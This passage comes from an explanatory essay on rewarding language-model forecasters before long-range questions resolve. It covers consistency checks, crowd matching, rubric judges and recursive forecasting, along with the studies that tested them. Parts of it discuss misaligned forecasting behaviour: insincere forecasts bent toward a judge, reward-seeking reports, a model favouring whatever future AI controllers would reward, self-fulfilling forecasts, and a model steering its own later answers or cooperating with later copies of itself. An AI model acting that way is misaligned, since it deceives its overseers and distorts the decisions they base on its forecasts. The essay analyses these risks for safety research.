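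The third copy would show how accurate the long forecasts could have been. If the first copy's long forecasts leaned towards the judge's preferences while its short forecasts stayed calibrated, that would be a real example of Requiem's behaviour, and the developer could see which insincerity tests detect it. The second copy would show whether leaving out long questions is enough to prevent the problem.

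## Rewarding a long forecast before it resolves

Replay supplies outcomes only for questions that fit inside the training window. To reward a forecast made today of whether a treaty will be in force in two years, a developer must either wait or base the reward on something other than the outcome. Such an interim reward can come from the model's forecasts of related events, a crowd or market, a judge who grades the reasoning, or the model's next forecast of the same event. All four are somewhat related to accuracy, but a bad forecaster could earn a high reward from any of them.

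| Source of the reward | When it arrives | A bad forecaster who would score well |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of related events | At once | One whose forecasts all fit the same mistaken picture |
| A crowd or market | At once, or when the price is next read | One who repeats the crowd's mistakes |
| A judge with a list of criteria | At once | One who argues carefully for the wrong number |
| The model's next forecast | After a week or a month, say | One who never changes the forecast |

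### Agreement with related forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures consistency by the profit a trader could make from a model's contradictions. Suppose the model gives the treaty a 60% chance of being in force and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance of not being in force. The trader may change either probability. Once the result is known, she earns the logarithm of the new probability of that result minus the logarithm of the old one.

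She moves both forecasts to 50%. If the treaty is in force, she loses 0.18 on the first question, where the model had given the correct answer 60%, and gains 0.22 on the second, where it had given the correct answer only 40%. If the treaty is not in force, the gain and the loss change places. She makes 0.04 either way. For forecasts a and b of an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

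which is zero when a and b add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a contradiction once the profit reaches 0.01, as it does for forecasts of 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini exceeded this limit on 58% of such pairs made from questions on forecasting sites.

The trader's profit is a difference in log score. It equals the amount by which the model's combined log score would improve, whatever happens to the treaty, if the model replaced 60% and 60% with 50% and 50%. This improvement can be small. Suppose the treaty has a 90% chance of being in force. The contradictory forecasts have a combined log score of −1.43, the consistent pair of 50% and 50% scores −1.39, and the correct pair of 90% and 10% has an expected score of −0.65. Making the forecasts consistent therefore closes about 5% of the gap between the contradictory pair and the correct pair.

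A forecaster can be perfectly consistent without knowing anything about the world. It could treat every event as a coin toss and never contradict itself, giving 50% to each of two unrelated events, 25% to both happening and 75% to at least one. Even a forecaster that answers 50% to everything, including combinations of events, passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use. The checks it fails include the two on conditional probabilities. One of these requires the chance of P times the chance of Q given P to equal the chance of both.

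In this paper, more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The forecasters were built on eight language models and answered questions that resolved by August 2024. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means forecasters with more contradictions, or more exam mistakes, had worse Brier scores.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions generated from news |
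|---|---|---|
| Trader's profit, all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Trader's profit, conditional-probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Trader's profit, event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The overall measure did only slightly better than the exam, which has nothing to do with forecasting, so much of the correlation may come from stronger models being better at everything. The conditional-probability check did much better than the exam, but the researchers tested few forecasters and chose this check after seeing the results for all ten checks.

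Paleka and colleagues also tested whether making a model more consistent, without training it, would improve its forecasts. Their system asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, adjusted the answers until the trader could no longer profit, and reported the adjusted forecast. These forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. The researchers warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting better.

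The main attraction is speed, since a developer can score a model today on the 3,000 checks that Paleka and colleagues built from questions that resolve by 2028. Each check requires several forecasts instead of one, and a second model to verify that the questions have the intended logical relationship.

### Does "Dutch Books for Language Models" weaken the measure?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, searched for the most profitable one against each of 15 models. They divided a stock's possible returns on the next trading day into four ranges and asked for the probabilities of all 14 events that can be built from those ranges. One model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. A trader who buys the first two bets and sells the third, with a third of her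 stake on each, is certain to make 0.011 per unit staked. This search finds any contradiction among the events, while Paleka and colleagues look only for the kinds on their list.

The results support ranking models by consistency, since the more consistent models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the average profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. A model could therefore become many times more consistent and gain very little accuracy.

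The way the developer asks the questions also matters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contradicted itself more when the prompt mentioned that the user had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%, and some irrelevant remarks raised the profit by an order of magnitude. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared, even though the model's parameters were the same. If a developer rewarded consistency among answers in a single prompt, the model would already earn nearly the full reward, so the developer would have to ask each question in a separate conversation and vary the irrelevant details.

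The study is stronger evidence against using consistency as a reward than against using it as a test. Its evidence about long horizons is slight. Questions about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead gave profits of 0.007 to 0.008, compared with 0.002 for the next day. Although these outcomes are years away, forecasting a single day's return doesn't show whether a model can forecast slow changes such as the fate of a treaty.

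*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared consistency with accuracy within each of seven models. The models read short records, such as a news source's past mistakes, and estimated the chance that a claim was true. In separate conversations, they estimated the chance that the source was careful, the chance that the claim was true if the source was careful, and the chance that it was true if the source was careless. To be consistent, a model's direct estimate must match the one implied by these three. For example, if the source is equally likely to be careful or careless, and the claim has an 80% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless, the direct estimate should be 60%.

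In every model, the direct answer tended to be less accurate the further it was from the combined pieces, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Potash points out that this is partly automatic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Where Gemini 3.8 Flash was most inconsistent, its direct answer was usually the worse of the two, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 the combined pieces were worse on average. A reward for closing the gap is the same whichever answer moves, so it could pull a good direct answer towards a bad combination.

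Consistency is more informative when the developer will soon check one of the forecasts. In the earlier example, the model gave 60% to next month's vote in parliament and 90% to the treaty that depended on it. Raising the forecast for the vote would remove the contradiction, but it would worsen the vote's Brier score on average if 60% was right. If the developer rewards both consistency and accuracy on the vote, the model earns more by lowering its forecast for the treaty. This limits the treaty forecast to 60% but provides no guidance below that. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an earlier paper by Andrews, proposes using the trader's guaranteed profit as a training penalty, which a developer could add to outcome rewards in this way.

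### Crowd forecasts and market prices

A developer could instead reward the model for matching a crowd of human forecasters. If the crowd's forecast is m and the model reports r, the reward could be −(r − m)². The model then does best by reporting the forecast it expects from the crowd. Suppose the evidence justifies 0.8 but the model expects the crowd to forecast 0.6. Reporting 0.6 maximizes its expected reward but worsens its expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20.

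Scoring a model against a crowd's later forecast helps because that forecast varies much less than the outcome, as in Levy's training on Polymarket prices. In the earlier example, it took about 84 independent outcomes to tell a forecast of 0.3 from one of 0.4. Suppose the developer instead scores the model against the market price a month later, and the price typically moves by 0.05 in a month. The variance of the price is then 0.0025, compared with 0.21 for the outcome, so one question gives as much information as 84 did before. This holds only if the market price is right on average.

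The crowd's accuracy can limit the model's. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, cite a 2024 comparison in which the general public's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.121 and superforecasters scored 0.096. A model that matched the public's forecasts perfectly would also have scored 0.121, although superforecasters did better on the same questions.

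A model trained to match a crowd's forecasts can end up more accurate than the crowd. If the crowd is sometimes 0.05 too high and sometimes 0.05 too low, and the model cannot tell which, training leads it to the average. Errors that always point the same way do not cancel. On PredictionBook, events more than five years away that were forecast at 50% happened only about 32% of the time. A model trained to match those forecasts would learn to forecast 50%, which adds 0.18², or about 0.032, to its average Brier score compared with forecasting 32%. The developer most needs a substitute for the outcome on long-range questions, but human forecasts on those questions have this bias and few markets cover them. If she pays people to make the forecasts instead, she has to judge their skill without outcomes too.

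The developer would also be deliberately training a human simulator, like the one in the story of the guarded diamond.

### Judges with a list of criteria

A rubric, a list of criteria with a score for each, leaves a judge less freedom to reward confidence and polish. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes the most detailed test of this approach on forecasts, using a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6.

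The model does its research in stages. At the end of each stage it writes down its evidence, its current probability and what to look for next, and the system clears the raw search results from its context. A judge, GLM-5.2, grades every stage under five headings: search, evidence, inference, probability and record-keeping. Each heading has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The reward is the average score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, but a serious fault such as an invented fact makes the reward −1. The grading doesn't use the outcome, so the developer can compute the reward on the day of the forecast.

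The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of staged research. They then trained one copy on the rubric with GRPO and another with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. The table shows the Brier scores.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
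| Untrained, with staged research | Not tested | 0.193 |
| Fine-tuned on examples of staged research | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Fine-tuned, then rubric rewards with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned, then rubric rewards with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | Not given | 0.134 |

On Polymarket, most of the improvement came before the model received any rubric reward. Staged research and fine-tuning lowered the Brier score by 0.059, and rubric rewards with PPO lowered it by another 0.015. With the standard deviation of 0.20 assumed earlier, reliably detecting a difference of 0.015 would take about 1,400 questions. The gain of 0.041 on ForecastBench is better evidence that the rubric helped, since about 190 questions would be enough to detect it.

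The same rubric made some forecasts worse under other conditions. When the researchers dropped staged research and the fine-tuning for it, and gave each answer a single grade, PPO left the ForecastBench score almost unchanged at 0.197. On Polymarket, the share of correct answers fell from 69.8% to 65.1%, and the Brier score rose from 0.221 to about 0.238. GRPO, trained the same way, improved both scores. The researchers could tell that the PPO version had become worse because the Polymarket questions resolved the next day. A developer who used the rubric only on ten-year questions would see the judge's grades rise but have no outcomes to compare them with.

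The researchers also checked 150 answers to 30 Polymarket questions for faulty reasoning and found that answers with faults were right about as often as answers without them. They conclude that bad reasoning cannot be detected from outcomes. But the result also raises a doubt about the whole approach, because if these faults do not reduce accuracy, rewarding a model for avoiding them may not improve its forecasts. Thirty questions resolving within days are too few to settle this, and faults might reduce accuracy more over longer horizons.

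The paper also proves that rubric rewards can train a model in the same direction as outcomes do, but with less noise. The proof assumes that the grade for a stage equals, on average, the final reward the model can expect from that point. Researchers can test this assumption on next-day questions, but not yet on ten-year ones.

A forecaster can meet all the criteria and still be far from the right number. Suppose 40% of all signed treaties enter into force within two years, but the share is 80% among treaties whose main signatories have already approved them. One forecaster might start from the first figure and another from the second, and both could search well, cite reliable sources and explain their choice. A judge who asks only whether each probability has a defensible basis may give them equal grades, and training would then favour neither answer. Grading this way also takes more work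 than looking up an outcome, because the judge has to read every stage of every answer.

### Predicting the next forecast

Arun proposes a different kind of interim reward, called recursive forecasting, which scores each forecast against the model's own later one. In the example of an election on 7 November, the developer asks the model on 7 August to predict the answer it will give on 7 September. In September she asks it to predict its 7 October answer, and in October she asks who will win. She scores the August answer against the September answer, the September answer against the October answer, and the October answer against the result, so no reward takes more than about a month.

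The arithmetic is that of temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton set out in 1988. The method estimates the value V of a state s, meaning the total reward to expect from there on, and corrects the estimate when the next state s′ arrives:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

Here r is any reward in between, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. In the election, V is the forecast probability, r is zero until the result, and γ is 1 because the developer does not discount. The formula moves each forecast partway towards the next one. With α at 0.1, a forecast of 0.5 followed by one of 0.6 becomes 0.51. A developer cannot edit a language model's forecast directly, so she would reward the model with the negative squared difference between the two forecasts.

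A long forecast can be rewarded before it resolves because the best forecast today equals the expected value of the best forecast tomorrow. Suppose a poll due in early September is equally likely to be good or bad for a candidate. A good poll would justify a 0.8 forecast that she wins, and a bad one would justify 0.4. The best forecast in August is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the evidence in August already gave reason to expect a higher forecast in September, the model should report the higher number in August.

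The scoring rewards the same answer. If the model reports 0.6 in August, the squared difference from its September forecast will be 0.04 whichever way the poll goes. If it reports 0.7, the difference will be 0.01 or 0.09, for an average of 0.05. In general, the expected penalty for reporting x is

$$\left(x - E[p_{t+1}]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p_{t+1})$$

where p_{t+1} is the next forecast. The model can reduce only the first term, and it is zero when x equals the next forecast's expected value.

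The October forecast earns the highest average reward if it equals the candidate's chance of winning. The September forecast should equal the expected October forecast, which is her chance of winning given the information available to the model in September, and the same holds for August. A model that maximizes only the coming month's reward therefore has an incentive to report its actual probability for an event three months away.

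Suppose the model forecasts 0.5 in August, 0.6 in September and 0.8 in October, and the candidate wins.

| Date | Forecast | Compared with | Error | Squared error | Brier score against the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 7 September | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 7 October | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The three errors add up to 0.5, the distance from the first forecast to the result. In a single chain they may all be positive, because the news may keep getting better. Over many chains, a good forecaster's errors should average zero at every step, and one month's error should not help predict the next month's. If positive errors usually follow positive ones, the model is reacting too slowly to news.

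### How a bias grows along the chain

Errors in the chain can add up. Suppose the model is slightly biased toward high forecasts, so that it maximizes its expected reward plus 0.04 times its forecast. With a squared penalty, it then reports 0.02 more than it expects its next forecast to be. The last forecast before the outcome is 0.02 too high. The one before that is 0.04 too high, because the model predicts the inflated last forecast and adds another 0.02. Twelve monthly steps before the outcome, the bias is 0.24. The table shows the forecasts for an event with a true chance of 0.50 when no news arrives.

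| Months before the outcome | Bias in the last forecast only | Bias at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The middle column shows an error that enters only once. As Arun notes, the same is true of a lack of skill. If the model cannot forecast elections well in October, that weakness affects its August forecast once, no matter how many steps separate the two.

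How fast the bias grows also depends on the scoring rule. Arun notes that a bias of this kind grows linearly under the Brier score but exponentially under the log score. Under the log score, each step shifts a small probability by an amount roughly proportional to that probability. A preference strong enough to move a forecast from 50% to 52% in one step would, over twelve steps, raise the forecast for an event with a true chance of 5% to about 12%.

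Training on the errors works against this growth. In the last column of the table, each forecast is followed a month later by one that is 0.02 lower. In any single real chain, movements caused by news would hide such a small drop. But if forecasts typically move by 0.08 in a month, the average over 64 unrelated chains has a standard error of 0.01, so a consistent drop of 0.02 would be detectable. Each drop lowers the model's reward, so training pushes the earlier forecast down. The same parameters produce all twelve forecasts, so correcting the error at one step may also correct it at the others.

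Training on interim errors cannot correct a mistake that all the forecasts share. In the middle column, every forecast agrees with the next, so every interim error is zero and only the outcome reveals the bias. A model that forecast 0.9 every month for an event with a true chance of 0.5 would get perfect interim rewards until the last step. Slow updating makes this more likely. Yuan and colleagues found that small models mostly changed their forecasts too little in response to news, and suggest that such models may weight old and new headlines equally. When a model updates slowly, its next forecast is easy to predict, so the interim rewards would do little to discourage slow updating.

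For a two-year question, the developer can't correct the model against the real outcome until two years have passed. Until then, something else has to make the later forecasts good, such as training on the outcomes of shorter questions. She could make better use of that training by combining the chain with replay. Suppose she has a twelve-month window and has trained the model on the outcomes of six-month questions. She asks the model for a forecast, as of the first day of the window, about an event 18 months later. She then asks again with news up to the last day of the window, when the event is six months away, and scores the earlier forecast against the later one. She can therefore reward the 18-month forecast immediately, six months before the outcome is known.

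This reward is only as good as the model's six-month forecasts on such questions. Longer horizons need more steps between the forecast and any outcome. For an event in 2036, even the forecast at the end of the window would be made almost ten years ahead, and nobody would have tested the model's forecasts at that range either.

### What the proposal requires

The final outcome must be trustworthy, because otherwise the model could earn reward for any prediction that its later forecasts agreed with. Arun describes two ways the outcome could be unreliable. Someone else might take control of the rewards. For example, a model asked to forecast whether AI systems will seize power might give the answer that those systems would reward afterwards. Or the measurement might not capture what the developer wants to know. Suppose she asks which method of detecting dangerous AI behaviour will prove best,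 and settles the answer by testing each method on models she deliberately made dangerous. The forecasting model would then be rewarded for naming the method that catches the dangers she knows how to build, even if that method misses real ones.

Arun recommends using recursive forecasting mainly for events that should resolve well before developers could lose control of the rewards. Even the last few forecasts before such a loss are unsafe, because rewards given shortly afterwards could still influence them. Earlier forecasts would in turn be predictions of these unsafe ones.

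The forecasts must also not change the events they predict. In one of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a shared system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The system predicts that competition will make most of them speed up. Each company sees the forecast and decides it can't risk being the only slow one, so the forecast comes true partly because the system made it. Each interim forecast in a chain is another chance to influence events in this way. A model that also works on other tasks between forecasts has even more ways to influence what happens. Arun suggests restricting such a model to forecasting, but acknowledges that this could make it much less useful.

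Finally, as in the tests for reward-seeking, the model has to believe that the developer will score it the way she says she will. This belief has to cover the whole chain, because the model has reason to forecast sincerely in August only if it expects the September and October forecasts to be sincere too. The developer doesn't have to score every forecast, since Arun expects the method to work almost as well if the model believes that she will reward it only some of the time.

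### Whether a chain makes a myopic model far-sighted

Arun's proposal, recursive forecasting, uses the temporal-difference update to get long-range information out of a model that optimizes only for the near future. It might seem to give up the safety that myopia provides, because the same update is a standard way to make a program plan ahead. A chess program, for instance, can learn the value of each position from the positions that follow, until the values of the first moves reflect the chance of winning.

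But the chess program becomes far-sighted by using its estimates to choose moves, which a forecaster that only reports numbers doesn't do. The model that makes the August forecast is rewarded in September according to how close the two forecasts are. It gains nothing if the candidate wins in November. It might gain by influencing its own September forecast, for example through notes that steer the later answer towards the earlier one, but the benefit ends with that month's score. The chain therefore gives the model less reason to interfere with distant events than a reward given after two years would.

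The objection holds for systems that act on the forecasts. Suppose a developer has a second model propose ten strategies for the treaty negotiations, asks the forecaster how likely each is to succeed, and trains the second model to propose whatever gets the highest forecast. Together, the two models optimize for an outcome two years away, even if each optimizes only for its own next reward. The second model may also find strategies that make the treaty look successful to whoever measures it. Arun warns against using recursive forecasts as training targets for this reason. He is also unsure how far a forecaster might learn to cooperate with later copies of itself to make rewards easier to earn.

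### What has been tested

Arun reports no experiment, and nobody seems to have published a test of recursive forecasting. A developer could run one in replay by training two copies of a model on six-month questions. She would score one copy's forecasts against the outcomes, and each of the other's monthly forecasts against its own forecast a month later. Only the second copy's last forecast would be scored against the outcome. Testing both copies on later six-month questions would show how much accuracy a model loses by training on interim rewards instead of outcomes, at least over six months.

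There is already evidence that models break the rule on which the chain depends. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting belief predicts how the belief will change. They fitted the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

where b_prior is the belief at the start, Δb is the change and ε is the error. For a good forecaster the slope β₁ should be zero. If forecasts of 0.8 rise by 0.03 on average and forecasts of 0.2 fall by 0.03, the slope is 0.1, and the model is becoming more convinced of whatever it already thought. He and colleagues found positive slopes across many models and subjects, including questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores.

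Recursive forecasting would penalize this kind of predictable change. But He and colleagues had another model judge beliefs at the start and end of a single piece of reasoning, so their results do not show how forecasts drift from month to month. The slope also has the same weakness as the other interim measures, since a model that never updates has a slope of exactly zero.

*Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Milkyway, the existing system that comes closest to learning from open questions. Milkyway returns to the same question several times before it resolves. After each visit, it compares its notes with earlier ones and looks for factors it failed to track, sources it should have checked and points where it became confident too early. It writes the lessons into a short set of instructions for its next visit, which are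 not allowed to contain predicted answers or facts about the case. After the question resolves, the system uses the outcome to decide which lessons to keep.

Wei and colleagues report that Milkyway forecasts better than comparable systems on FutureX and FutureWorld, and that its revised instructions help more than asking the question again. This suggests that changes between forecasts of an open question contain useful information. However, Milkyway changes only its written instructions, not the model's parameters, and it never rewards a forecast for matching the next one. FutureX runs in weekly rounds and FutureWorld in daily ones, so the results come from short horizons, where developers can already use outcomes.
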